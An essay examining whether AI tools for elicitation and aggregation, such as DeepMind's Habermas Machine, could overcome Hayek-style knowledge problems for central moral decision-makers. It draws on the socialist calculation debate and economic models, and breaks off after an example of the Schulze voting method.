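# Whether AI-Mediated Deliberation Dissolves the Moral Knowledge Problem

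## The moral knowledge problem and what it would take to dissolve it

The moral knowledge problem is the claim that a central body cannot obtain the knowledge it would need to settle moral questions well for everyone. A central body is any single institution, group or AI system that decides moral questions on behalf of many people, such as a parliament that legislates on assisted dying or a company that decides which requests its chatbot will refuse. The claim adapts an argument by the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that no central planner could run an economy well. He argued that the knowledge a planner needs is scattered among millions of people, that they cannot put all of it into words, and that some of it does not exist until they trade.

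Researchers now use AI systems to question large numbers of people, to draft statements that a divided group can endorse, and to predict from records of behaviour what someone would say or choose. AI-mediated deliberation is discussion among people in which an AI system collects, summarises or reconciles what they say. If such tools could gather the knowledge Hayek thought nobody could gather, the objection to central moral decisions might no longer hold, depending on what exactly the objection is.

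### Hayek's argument about the economy

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the real economic problem is how to use knowledge that no one has as a whole. If someone knew every resource in a country, every technique for using it and everyone's preferences, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of pure logic. Economists had already worked out the condition that the answer must meet: the rate at which one good can replace another at the margin must be the same in all their uses. But nobody ever has all this knowledge, because it exists only as incomplete and often contradictory pieces in separate people's heads.

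Hayek held that everybody plans, and that the dispute was over whether one authority or many separate people should do it. He proposed to settle it by asking which arrangement makes fuller use of what people know. The answer depends on the kind of knowledge. Scientific knowledge consists of general rules, and Hayek conceded that a committee of suitable experts might command the best of it, though someone would still have to pick the experts. Other knowledge concerns the circumstances of "time and place". For example, a shipper makes a living from tramp steamers that would otherwise sail half empty, an estate agent knows about openings that will be gone next month, and somebody on a factory floor knows that a machine is standing idle. Society benefits from this knowledge only if the people who have it make the decisions that depend on it or take an active part in them.

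Hayek gave two reasons why reporting it all to a central office, though possible in principle, would fail. First, economic problems arise only because things change, and by the time the office has received a report and sent back an order, the steamer has left. Second, the office would have to receive the knowledge as statistics, which lump together items that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Hayek therefore left decisions with the "man on the spot".

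That man knows little beyond his own surroundings, and prices supply the rest. In Hayek's example, a source of tin dries up or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal. The price rises, and users of tin economise. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn, and the adjustment spreads through the economy although hardly anyone involved knows what set it off. Hayek compared the price system to telecommunications, with producers watching a few pointers as an engineer watches dials. He did not think the adjustments were perfect. In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, the English text of a 1968 lecture, Hayek (2002) insisted on comparing a market with the other methods actually available, not with an ideal in which a central computer holds everything that anyone knows. The 1945 essay was part of the socialist calculation debate, a long dispute over whether planners could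 do without market prices, and advances in AI have reopened that debate.

### The same argument about morals

In *The Problem of Moral Dirigisme*, the economist Mario Rizzo (2005) applied the planner's knowledge problem to the state's use of law to make people act morally, which he called "moral dirigisme". He argued that people choose among particular acts, such as what to say to the host after a dull dinner party, rather than between honesty and kindness in general. To apply a principle to such an act, they need facts, such as whether the host expects the literal truth or only some expression of goodwill. These facts are local and short-lived, and outsiders often cannot verify them, so the state has to legislate in terms that ignore most of them. People then have little reason to find out or use what is special about their own case, since the law makes no allowance for it, and what they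 do under the law will be right only by chance.

Rizzo assumed, in the central body's favor, that everyone shares one moral theory and that the state knows it. He argued that the difficulty remains whichever theory it is. Utilitarians, who aim at the greatest total benefit, need to know that a drug does more for a person in poor health during an influenza outbreak than at other times. People who regard honesty as a strict duty still need to know what their words will mean to the hearer. Rizzo also allowed that relatives and friends may know someone well enough to judge, for example, whether a loan would do that person lasting good. The state's problem is therefore its distance from the case, and the argument would not apply to a central body that could get close enough.

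This version of the argument has a limited reach. Rizzo wrote about conduct that a state could leave to individuals, and he treated justice as an exceptional case. But many moral questions need one answer that many people share. Hospitals, for example, need a common rule on who receives the next donated organ, and no single patient or surgeon has local knowledge of every case. For such questions, the argument cannot support letting everyone decide alone. It can show only that a central body decides with poor knowledge, and then it matters how poor that knowledge is and why.

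### Four obstacles

Hayek and the writers who followed him ran together several difficulties that a tool might remove one at a time.

Dispersal is the simplest form of the problem. Many people each hold part of the relevant knowledge. When a family decides whether an elderly mother can go on living alone, her doctor knows how fast her illness is likely to progress, a neighbour has noticed that she leaves the stove on, a son knows what the family can pay, and only she knows how much she dreads a care home. Each of them could write down the important point in a sentence, but someone has to collect those sentences before the decision is due. That is easy enough for one family and hard for a country.

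Another obstacle is tacitness, which means that people know things they cannot put into words or do not see as morally relevant. A nurse may be able to tell that a patient is frightened without being able to explain how, and Hayek, in the 1968 lecture, wrote of skills that people could not recite to a government agency. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) describes a case of unnoticed relevance. A software developer knows that a cache, a temporary store that makes a program faster, keeps users' data for 72 hours after a deletion request. The developer sees this as a trade-off between storage cost and performance. Because that description is complete for engineering purposes, the developer has no reason to look for another, and the question of privacy never comes up. An instruction to report anything with ethical implications would not help, because the developer would already have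 to know which details have them. Experience may not help either. Gogoll suggests, as a hypothesis for others to test, that senior engineers may be so practised in technical categories that they find it harder to see a detail in any other way.

The developer, however, could immediately state the 72 hours if somebody asked what happens to data after deletion. Good questions can draw out knowledge that people don't realize is relevant. But the nurse can't put this knowledge into words, so no interview would elicit it, and a central body would have to infer it from what the nurse does.

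A harder obstacle is that some knowledge does not exist until people deal with one another. Hayek called competition a procedure for discovering facts that would otherwise stay unknown or at least unused, but those facts could have existed all along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* gives the argument a stronger reading. There is no truth about what the price should be until sellers have named prices and buyers have accepted or refused them, so no computer could find it, however powerful. *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence*, a 1982 note by the economist James Buchanan, goes further. It argues that people do not bring finished preferences to a market but learn what they will choose by choosing, so even an omniscient designer could not duplicate the result. Buchanan allowed an exception if people have no free will. A defender of central bodies does not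 need to deny free will, however, because a forecast of people's choices can be good without being infallible.

People may generate moral knowledge through conversation or experience. Two sisters quarrelling over their late father's house may discover as they argue that neither minds much about the money and that each had wanted him to consult her. Learning from experience takes longer. A couple expecting their first child may agree to split the nights evenly and learn only after some months of broken sleep what a fair split between them would be. A questionnaire sent to either household beforehand would have collected sincere answers but missed what they later learned. Whole societies can be in the same position. For example, people had to form the concept of sexual harassment before anyone could use it to make a complaint.

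The last obstacle to moral knowledge is the lack of a signal that a moral answer is wrong. A firm that charges more than its customers will pay soon finds out, because it loses them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is the merit of markets, since traders lose money on their mistakes and adjust, while officials who spend other people's money have reason to hide theirs. Hayek likewise held that disappointed expectations bring people's plans into line, through a process he called negative feedback. Parents can lack such feedback, as when a father forbids his daughter to see a friend, she stops mentioning the friend, and he takes her silence for success. Governments do receive protests and petitions, but these show only that people disagree with a decision, which they may do even when it is right.

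The argument from correction is weaker than it looks as a case against central bodies in particular, because individuals who act wrongly do not go bankrupt either. Individuals are, however, closer to the people they affect. And when many people try different answers at the same time, everyone can compare them, which is impossible with a single answer for the whole country.

### Nothing like a price

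Hayek showed that a planner lacks knowledge, but he could also point to prices, which put that knowledge to use without a planner. Gogoll finds no counterpart to prices for ethically relevant knowledge. Inside a firm, budgets reflect scarcity and performance targets summarize information about output, so failures of coordination become visible over time. But a cache that violates users' privacy raises no price, and discriminatory training data do not appear as a cost, at least until someone outside the firm has been harmed.

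Gogoll calls the result the ethical knowledge gap, in which people lack the knowledge they need for an ethically informed decision when they make it, even though the organisation as a whole may have it. One of his examples is an imaginary insurer that builds software to set its prices. A data engineer knows that one step converts customers' addresses into census data about their neighbourhoods, which correlate strongly with race and income. The actuaries know that the resulting scores feed into health and life insurance. The lawyers know that in many jurisdictions using race is illegal and the legality of using proxies for it is unclear. The marketing team knows that the company advertises its fairness, and the managers know that it ought to avoid such proxies. Only someone who knew all five things would see that the company may be charging people by the racial make-up of their neighbourhood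 while advertising its fairness. If the engineer works this out and speaks up, colleagues may answer that it sounds like a question for the legal department, which does not understand the software. Gogoll calls this credibility attenuation, meaning that listeners discount what people say outside their recognised expertise.

He also gives the gap a simple measure. Let *R* be the set of ethically relevant relations in a decision, each of them a pairing of a technical fact with a fact about its context, and let *U* be the set of those that actually become available to act on. The gap is then

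*G* = 1 − |*U*| / |*R*|

In Gogoll's worked example, which uses invented numbers, a decision contains ten such relations. Six are visible, meaning that for each one, someone has both of the facts needed. People recognise three of these as ethical matters, and one of the three is discussed enough to shape the decision. The gap is 1 − 1/10, or 0.9.

Gogoll infers that fixing one stage while leaving the others alone brings no net improvement, but his arithmetic supports a weaker conclusion. If an AI system made all ten relations visible by interviewing every employee and pooling the answers, but people still recognised half of what was visible and acted on a third of what they recognised, they would act on between one and two relations, and the gap would fall to about 0.83. That is the modest gain one should expect from a tool that only collects information. Gogoll's model is also a conceptual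 sketch about software firms. Nobody has measured such a gap for a society, and the model extends to parliaments only by analogy.

Markets do badly at passing on moral information. *The epistemic division of labour in markets* (Herzog 2020) opens with messages about exhausting hours and sweatshop conditions that British customers of the clothing chain Primark found stitched into their purchases in 2014. A year earlier, more than 1,100 garment workers had died in the collapse of the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh. Prices had coordinated the flow of clothes from Asia to British shops without carrying any information about the working conditions of the people who sewed them. Shoppers can't infer those conditions from the price tag either, since a more expensive shirt may reflect better conditions or something else entirely. The extra cost of labour safety can be small. Herzog cites a 2013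 figure of 90 cents for a pair of jeans made in Bangladesh. Hayek counted it as a strength of prices that users of tin need not know why tin has become scarce. But the reason may matter most for a moral judgement, and Herzog's buyer of tin does not know whether she is helping to make cans or toxins.

Central bodies supply part of the information that prices omit. Herzog observes that people who buy yoghurt in a well-regulated country can focus on price and flavour because regulators check the dairy's hygiene, and courts and a free press check the regulators. She calls such arrangements an epistemic infrastructure. Much of it consists of expert knowledge, which Hayek was willing to let an authority hold.

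The moral knowledge problem is harder than the economic one because morality has no equivalent of market prices, so nothing automatically supplies the knowledge a decision-maker lacks. This also leaves critics of central bodies without a proven alternative. In *Moral Dirigisme*, a 2003 working paper, Rizzo held that the moral argument doesn't need one, because people who are free to act on their own local knowledge will, in certain cases, apply moral norms better than a planner would. That is plausible where the people with the knowledge also make the decision. But when many people have to live under one answer, a central body may know rather little and still do no worse than the alternatives.

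### What "moral knowledge" could mean

Moral knowledge can mean knowledge of ordinary facts that bear on a moral question, like the 72 hours. Most of what Rizzo and Gogoll discuss is of this kind. It can also mean skill in judging, like that of a guest who is neither cruel nor dishonest at the end of a bad evening, or knowledge of moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks, for instance that slavery is wrong.

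Philosophers disagree over whether there are any moral truths in that sense. If there are none, much of the moral knowledge problem remains. Dispersal remains because the doctor, the neighbour and the son hold plain facts. Tacitness remains because the developer's blind spot concerns a fact, and because Rizzo's argument requires only that people can judge a case well or badly by standards they accept themselves. The point about generation becomes stronger. In Buchanan's account, the market order does not exist apart from the trading that produces it. If a fair settlement is likewise whatever people arrive at by fair means, a central body has nothing to look up in advance.

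If there are no moral truths, the idea of correction has to be restated, because an answer can only be wrong by people's own standards, perhaps because they would reject it after living with it for a while. A central body could in principle detect that by going back and asking them.

If there are moral truths, some of this reverses. A truth about slavery would have held before anyone discussed it, so conversation would help people find and frame it, not create it. A committee of moral experts might then know the general principles best, as Hayek's committee of scientists knows the general rules of chemistry, although someone would have to identify the experts, and people disagree about who they are. But errors would be harder to correct, because a society can be content with an answer that is badly wrong, and the people who suffer under it may be the ones nobody asks. A survey showing general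 satisfaction would then be no evidence that the central body was right.

### Dissolving, reducing and moving the problem

Most of the AI tools at issue combine elicitation, which means drawing out people's views or values through questions, interviews or votes, with aggregation, which means combining many people's views into one output. Both are directly relevant to dispersal. Whether they help with the remaining obstacles depends on the details of each tool.

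A tool dissolves the moral knowledge problem if, once a central body has it, none of the four obstacles still counts against that body. The tool would have to gather the fragments of moral knowledge while they are still current and bring out what people cannot say or do not think worth mentioning. It would also have to either host the conversations and experiences in which moral knowledge forms or reliably predict where they would lead. After the decision, it would have to show when the answer was wrong. It would not have to do any of this perfectly, because an obstacle counts against a central body only if it makes that body do worse than some other realistic way of settling the question. Hayek asked critics to judge markets against the alternatives, and the same standard should apply to central bodies.

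A tool that removes only some of the obstacles reduces the problem but does not dissolve it. How much it helps depends on the question. When a choice depends mainly on scattered facts, as with where a town should put its night shelter, bringing those facts together could solve most of the problem. It could help very little when people have not yet formed a view on the question.

A tool moves the problem if it resolves a difficulty in one place and the difficulty reappears in another. Hayek pointed out in 1945, for example, that handing a decision to the best experts merely shifts the difficulty to selecting them. A tool can also reduce the problem while moving it. Suppose a system pools a million people's answers to questions its designers wrote. It has overcome a great deal of dispersal, but the designers had to know beforehand which questions were worth asking, and they may have been no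 better able to know that than the developer with the cache.

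## Whether AI could replace the knowledge that markets produce

The socialist calculation debate is a century old and has revived repeatedly as computers have improved. The economy is an easier test of whether AI can inform a central body than morality is, because firms record what they do and their accounts show whether it made money. If AI could not give economic planners the knowledge they lack, there would be little reason to expect it to supply missing moral knowledge. Success in the economy would be weaker evidence about morality, because markets have features that morality lacks.

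### The calculation debate

The debate began in Vienna after the First World War. The economist Otto Neurath argued that the war had shown a government could plan a complex economy, and that money might become unnecessary. Ludwig von Mises disagreed in 1920, though he did not object to the aim of making poor people better off, as Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* explains. He argued that without private ownership of machines, land and raw materials, nobody would trade them, so they would have no prices. Engineers could tell the planners that either steel or concrete would hold up a bridge, but nobody could tell them which material the rest of the economy could more easily spare.

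Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, two socialist economists, answered in the 1930s that planners could set the prices themselves. In Lange's scheme, a planning board starts with arbitrary prices, then raises a price when demand exceeds supply and lowers it when supply exceeds demand, so it only needs to track its stocks of goods. Boettke, Candela and Truitt's *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2024) quotes the socialist economist Robert Heilbroner, who recalled that Lange seemed at the time to have won decisively. Heilbroner wrote this in 1990, as the Soviet system was failing, and had by then concluded that Mises was right.

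Hayek's 1945 essay, which based its argument on how scattered and fast-changing knowledge is, belongs to the same exchange. Lange returned to the dispute in *The Computer and the Market*, published in 1967, after his death. He remarked that if he were rewriting his old essay, he would simply put the planner's equations on an electronic computer and have the solution "in less than a second". He considered the market a computing device too, but a slow, pre-electronic one whose trial and error caused booms and slumps.

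Lange was more cautious in the rest of the essay. He conceded that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and that the market would still have to confirm a computer's forecasts of what consumers would buy. He also pointed out that investment creates new wants, writing that people wanted television sets because there was a television industry. He considered this a weakness of markets, because current prices contain no information about wants that don't exist yet, and concluded that planners should decide on long-term investment.

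Computing power has grown enormously since then, so the dispute is now mainly about where the numbers in the equations would come from. Hayek stressed this problem in a 1982 reply to Lange, which Boettke and colleagues quote. He wrote that an economist may assume that certain facts exist without knowing them, but may not then assume that a planner knows them without showing how the planner would find out. Modern AI offers a possible answer because it can learn from the records people leave as they work and shop.

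### When headquarters should decide

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make the most careful case for that answer in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They ask when a headquarters should own and control what local managers now control, and do not claim that AI will make it possible to plan a whole economy. Their model has just three parties, which can stand for two café managers and the head office of a café chain.

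Each of the three decides how much effort to put in, for instance in learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and no contract can specify this effort in advance. Afterwards they divide the proceeds, and anyone who owns a café has a stronger bargaining position because she could run it without the others. Each bears the full burden of her own effort but receives only part of what it adds, so all of them tend to do too little. The better form of ownership is the one that gives them more reason to make an effort.

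The coordination multiplier, λ, is at least 1 and measures how much more a manager's effort adds when headquarters directs both cafés together, perhaps because they share deliveries. The local autonomy parameter, α, is the share of a manager's contribution with headquarters that she could achieve alone in her own café, and it lies between 0 and 1.

The parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a standard rule from game theory. Each party receives what its arrival would add, on average, if the parties arrived in random order. A manager has a one in three chance of arriving last, a one in six chance of arriving when only headquarters is there, and a one in two chance of arriving before headquarters. If she arrives before headquarters, she adds only what she can produce alone, because the managers cannot team up without headquarters.

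Suppose that one more hour spent on local tastes adds €60 when a manager works with headquarters and one café, and that α is 0.2. What she gains by arriving last is the same whoever owns the cafés, so it drops out of the comparison. If headquarters owns both, her hour adds 60λ when only headquarters is there, and nothing when headquarters is absent, because she has no café to work in. On average that is worth 10λ to her. If she owns her café, the hour adds €60 in the first case and €12 in the second, which averages out at 10 + 6, or €16. Her incentive is therefore stronger under central ownership if λ is greater than 1.6. In general, the condition is

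λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés as when it doesn't. Central ownership is therefore certainly better above the threshold, and may be better somewhat below it.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's objection. Suppose a café is worthless to anyone without its manager's knowledge, and the manager cannot pass that knowledge on. Even if headquarters owns both cafés, it and the first manager cannot benefit from the second café without the second manager. The first manager therefore leaves the coordination gain out of her calculation, and her hour is worth €10 to her under central ownership and €16 under local ownership. Local ownership is better whenever α is above zero, however large λ is.

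AI changes the result if it can put local knowledge into a form that headquarters can hold. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that it does this by making old records readable, learning skills from data on experts at work, and finding patterns that no person could have listed. A shopkeeper once knew better than any executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's analysts can now see this in the sales data. Once the knowledge can be transferred with the café, the first result holds again, and central ownership is better if λ exceeds 1 + 3α.

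Knowledge that can travel may still be too much for headquarters to take in. If there are *N* cafés and headquarters can handle only *K* of them at a time, and the managers are alike, central ownership is certain to be better when

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, a headquarters that can handle 25 of them needs a λ of about 4.8. If AI lets it handle all 100, a λ of about 1.2 is enough.

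The model makes Hayek's argument more precise. He was right to leave decisions with the man on the spot if that man's knowledge could not be moved, and whether it can be moved depends partly on technology. In the terms of the moral knowledge problem, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig have shown how AI could overcome dispersal and some tacitness. But they assume that the manager's knowledge already exists and only needs to be transferred. Tastes change, so somebody has to keep learning them after the first transfer. The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), which summarises a theoretical paper by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, describes how AI could reduce this learning. People who learn something for their own purposes also add to what everyone knows. If AI agents give them less reason to learn, shared knowledge shrinks, and in the extreme case useful general knowledge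 gradually disappears.

### Cookies, satellites and larger firms

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig draw evidence from the 1980s, when the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies ran its shops with an expert system at headquarters. Headquarters used the software, which relied on forecasts of customer traffic, to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. The shop's manager carried out the plan. From 1987, Walmart linked its stores to its head office by satellite, and managers at the head office decided what each store would stock.

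Retail has also become more concentrated. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. The share of retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017. Other studies that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig review find that firms which invest heavily in information technology grow larger.

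Most of this happened before modern AI, and big firms can also grow by buying rivals. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say only that the trends are consistent with their model. A more basic limit is that these companies planned inside a market. Mrs. Fields bought flour at prices its own system had not set, and its customers could go to another bakery. Boettke and colleagues make a similar point using Ronald Coase, an economist who asked why firms exist if prices coordinate people so well. He answered that negotiating a price for every task costs money, so up to a point it is cheaper for a manager to give orders. Firms find that point by competing with firms of other sizes. A planner who merged the whole economy into one firm would have no other firms to compare it with.

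Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list forces that favour local decisions. Some knowledge may be hard to codify, such as what a person reads in a face or how to handle cases too rare to provide much data. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars has to act without waiting for instructions from Earth. Laws may require a human decision, and people may want a human judge to pass sentence. AI could even help local branches by making it easy to send them what headquarters knows. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect human advantages in skill to shrink as AI improves, which seems right. The wish for a human judge is different because it does not depend on the judge knowing more than a machine.

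A planner with excellent knowledge could also use it to do harm. Acemoglu, writing for Project Syndicate in 2023, gave the example of the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. He argued that Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as he could.

### Knowledge that competition creates

The standard reply to the planners is that they misunderstand the problem. Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, argue that Lange treated it as computing with data, when the real task is to discover knowledge that emerges only as people exchange what they own. Don Lavoie, whose 1985 history of the debate persuaded many economists to reexamine it, had argued the same about the computers of his day. On this view, firms learn their costs only by trying to produce something while competing with others for the same workers and materials.

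In 1968, Hayek compared competition to a sporting event, which nobody would hold if they already knew who would win. He concluded that nobody can measure how well competition discovers facts in the cases where it is useful, because an observer would already need to know those facts. People can only check whether societies that use competition do better overall than others. Hayek thought history clearly showed that they do, but such a broad comparison cannot show how much of their success is due to discovery, or how a planner with modern AI would have done.

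Israel Kirzner, an economist of the same school as Mises and Hayek, added that having information is different from noticing what to do with it. The Cosmos Institute's essay *AI won't fix central planning* retells his story of a mother with a teething child. A salesman sells her a toy for five dollars. It soothes the child, but then she sees that it is only marbles in a clear plastic container, which she could have made at home for less than a dollar. She had every fact she needed but had not acted on them because she lacked what Kirzner called alertness.

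The story doesn't help the case against AI much. The mother was tired and distracted, but a system with a list of everything in her kitchen could run through the combinations without getting tired, and might well have suggested the marbles. Kirzner's entrepreneur notices an opportunity that is already there, and computers are good at searching through existing possibilities. *Creativity and/or Alertness* (Kirzner 1999) contrasts this figure with Joseph Schumpeter's entrepreneur, who disrupts an existing equilibrium. A product that changes what people want is a harder case for a planner.

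The Cosmos Institute's example is the Walkman, the portable cassette player that Sony launched in 1979. Sony co-founder Akio Morita had noticed that people took large stereos to the beach and played music in their cars. The company's market research found no demand for a tape player that could not record, and according to EBSCO, Morita had to persuade the board of directors that it would sell. Sony expected to sell 5,000 a month and sold 50,000 in the first two months, according to ProQuest (2019). The Cosmos Institute argues that Sony could not have arrived at the Walkman by asking people what they wanted, no matter how many it asked, since people wanted one partly because it existed.

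Morita was also partly wrong. Kristensen relates that Morita, after trying a prototype with his golf partner, wanted a button to quieten the music so that two people listening together could talk. The first Walkman had two headphone sockets and an orange button for conversation. Sony dropped both from later models, according to Commoncog, presumably because most people listened alone. If so, even Morita, who had foreseen the demand, learned how people would use the Walkman only after they had used it.

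The Walkman is good evidence that surveys can miss a want that people have yet to form, but weaker evidence that nobody could have predicted it. Morita made his guess by watching what people did, such as taking stereos to the beach, and a model trained on records of behaviour might have detected the same pattern. The Walkman is also famous because it succeeded. Companies lose money on other products they launch against their researchers' advice, so we cannot tell from one success how often a bold guess beats a forecast.

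Prices also could not have guided Morita, because no price existed for a personal stereo before he made one. Lange made the same point about television sets. In a market, Morita could act on a guess that most of his colleagues rejected, and Sony would have lost money if he had been wrong.

### Self-driving cars and the bank manager

Defenders of markets often combine this argument with one about tacit knowledge. Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who made the idea famous, wrote that no schooling in the theory of the motorcar could replace a driver's skill. Cars can now drive themselves. If driving is typical of tacit knowledge, machines could eventually acquire the knowledge that lets a nurse tell that a patient is frightened.

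Polanyi's remark is still true, since nobody gave self-driving cars a complete theory of driving. They learned largely from examples, much as people do. But their success shows that it was wrong to infer from his remark that a skill nobody can put into words has to stay with the person who has it.

The Cosmos Institute replies that driving is a special case because a car deals with physical objects and can take only a few actions. A bank manager who senses that something is wrong with a borrower is interpreting a person, drawing on years in the same town. The essay concludes that more processing power would not help close this kind of gap. That is an assertion about what machines cannot learn, and people once made similar assertions about driving.

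A better reason to treat the two cases differently is that cars produce vast records and everyone agrees on what counts as a crash. A bank learns whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants its manager turned away would have. Somebody also has to choose what to record. The Cosmos Institute observes that a bank may keep the transcript of a meeting and leave out the handshake. A model cannot learn from what is missing. AI can therefore acquire tacit skill when there are many recorded examples and a clear way to tell good performance from bad. Where either is missing, progress will be slower, however much computing power is available.

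Driving also doesn't involve generating new knowledge. Millions of people could drive before any machine learned to, so the machine only had to acquire an existing skill. In 1978, nobody had walked through a city with their own music playing, so there was no such experience for a machine to learn from. A 2026 preprint, *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, makes a related argument about language models, which learn from data that a market economy has produced. If planners abolished the market, the data would describe an economy that no longer existed, and no bidding would show what steel or labour was worth in other uses.

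### Experiments run by a planner

Perhaps a planner could try products out instead of predicting what people will want. A ministry of electronics could make a few thousand portable cassette players, put them in shops and see whether anyone bought them. Sony learned of its mistake by counting sales, and a ministry could do the same. Lange wanted socialist economies to keep their shops, and the computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell agree. They have proposed that people receive certificates for the hours they work and spend them on whatever they like. The planners would watch what sells and use computers to work out how to make it with the least labour.

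Boettke and colleagues object that an hour of labour has no fixed value to use in calculations. What it adds depends on how much of a product the economy makes, which depends on what people want to buy, which depends on what they have earned. Prices in a competitive market adjust to all of this at once. Under the proposal, one calculation would determine how many hours of labour a radio requires and another would show how many hours people would give up for it, but no mechanism would bring the two figures into line. Dapprich and Greenwood, however, argue in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate* that recent technology does make planning more feasible.

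The planners have a reasonable case for goods that people buy in much the same amounts every year. Samothrakis, whom Boettke and colleagues quote, argues that most people share their top priorities, such as food, shelter and electricity, and that machine learning can forecast demand that changes slowly. Boettke and colleagues answer that people want different kinds of homes, since one household would give up a garden for an extra bedroom and another would do the reverse. This is true, but AI has become good at handling that kind of detail. Their stronger answer is that a person's need to communicate may have stayed the same for decades, but no one could have worked out from records of landline calls how many smartphones to make.

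A planner who experiments with new things faces two difficulties. First, somebody has to think of the experiment, and Boettke and colleagues argue that central planning reduces the number of people who can notice a problem and act on it. AI weakens this objection, because a central body could set thousands of AI agents to work on new ideas. If they were all copies of one model, however, they might all overlook the same thing. Second, if the central body has to approve each trial, it may refuse those that look foolish, as the Walkman did to most people at Sony. Hayek warned in his 1968 lecture that discovery fails wherever a majority can stop a few people from trying something new.

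The other difficulty is ending failed experiments, because losses do not force a ministry to stop as they do a firm. The planner could commit to ending them by giving every team a fixed budget, letting the teams bid against each other for materials, and closing any team whose products do not sell. That might work quite well, but it would work because the planner had stopped deciding what to make and set up something very like a market, with the state as owner.

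In the economy, then, a central body with good AI can collect much scattered knowledge, learn many skills that people cannot describe, and forecast steady demand. It can also discover new wants, provided that it lets many people or machines act on ideas it doesn't share and accepts the results. How much the need to generate new knowledge hinders a planner depends on how much of the economy consists of goods with steady demand, like bread, and how much consists of new kinds of products, as the Walkman once was, and nobody in the debate has measured this.

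### From markets to morals

Part of this also applies to moral questions. If AI can bring scattered facts about customers to a head office, it can bring scattered facts about patients or tenants to a ministry. The café model also suggests, by loose analogy, which moral questions suit a central body. No hospital can run a fair national queue for kidneys by itself, so α is close to zero and almost any gain from coordination favours a common rule, as long as the relevant knowledge can be passed on to the central body. When a guest decides what to say to a host after a dull dinner, α is close to 1 and there is little to coordinate.

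The worry about incentives applies here too. A café manager has less reason to study her neighbourhood when she gains less from what she learns. Rizzo made the same point about people under a moral law that ignores their circumstances. An AI system that always supplied the answer might have this effect even if its answers were good, because people would get less practice judging for themselves and the system would have fewer new human judgements to learn from.

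The lesson of the self-driving car applies only partly to moral knowledge. A model can learn how experienced nurses respond to frightened patients if there are enough recordings. But a record of moral judgements contains nothing like a crash to show which were bad. The model would learn the judgements people tend to make, including their shared mistakes, and somebody would still have to decide whose judgements to count as good.

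The analogy fails most clearly for experiments. Sales of the Walkman settled whether it was a good product in the sense that mattered to Sony, which made it to sell. A moral rule, however, can be popular and still be wrong. Suppose a city allows landlords to ask for references from an applicant's previous neighbours. After a year, most residents may be pleased with the quieter buildings, while a few people whose old neighbours disliked them can't find anywhere to live. The city would know the results of its experiment but would still have to decide whether the rule is fair.

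Money also let Sony compare the earnings of a cassette player with those of a radio that would have used the same factory. The city has no unit for comparing a quiet stairwell with a refused tenancy. And if the Walkman had failed, Sony would have borne much of the loss from its own mistake, whereas the councillors who passed the rule on references already have homes. Markets share this last defect to some extent, since a firm can profit from something that harms people who never bought it. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) argues that the consequences of competition in new products are unpredictable and do not always serve the common good.

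The absence of prices does not by itself rule out discovery in morals. Lavoie used science as an example of discovery that nobody plans. Physicists pursue rival ideas, criticise one another's work and decide through journals and conferences which results to trust, and the truth of a theory does not depend on what anyone would pay for it. But a physicist's prediction can fail in the laboratory even when all her colleagues believe it. In morals the nearest thing to a failed prediction is an objection from someone who has to live with the answer, such as the tenant who explains that his neighbours disliked him because he complained about the damp. Unlike a falling sales figure, the objection contains a reason, which may be one that nobody on the council had thought of. But the council can ignore the tenant for as long as its other voters are content, whereas a firm that ignores its losses eventually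 has to close.

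## Consensus statements written by the Habermas Machine

An AI mediator could make objections like the tenant's harder to ignore by including them in a text that the whole group then judges. Researchers at Google DeepMind built such a mediator, the Habermas Machine, and named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate. It writes consensus statements, which are intended to win the endorsement of everyone in a group.

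### From five opinions to one statement

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A group usually has five members, who never talk to one another. Each spends five minutes writing a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The paragraphs average 65 words, and most give a reason as well as a position.

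The machine consists of two language models. The first reads all the paragraphs and writes 16 candidate statements. The second uses each member's paragraph to predict how that member would rank the candidates, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The machine repeats this process to produce a short list, which contains four statements according to *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025). The members then rank the short list themselves, and the same voting rule picks the statement that goes back to the group.

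Each member now writes a private critique of that statement. The machine generates new candidates based on the critiques, and the members rank a new short list. Finally, they choose between the first winner and the revised one. The whole round takes about 15 minutes.

The first model was trained on statements that people in earlier groups had rated highly, and the second on how people in those groups had ranked the statements they saw.

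### The Schulze method

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. Suppose statement A would give 16-year-olds the vote in all elections, B would do so only in local elections, and C would keep the voting age at 18. Five people rank them as follows.

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 2 | C | B | A |
| 1 | B | A | C |

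Only one of the five people puts B first, so a count of first choices would leave A and C tied and B last. If the group then dropped B, A would beat C by 3 to 2. The Schulze method instead selects B, because B beats both A and C by 3 to 2 in head-to-head comparisons.

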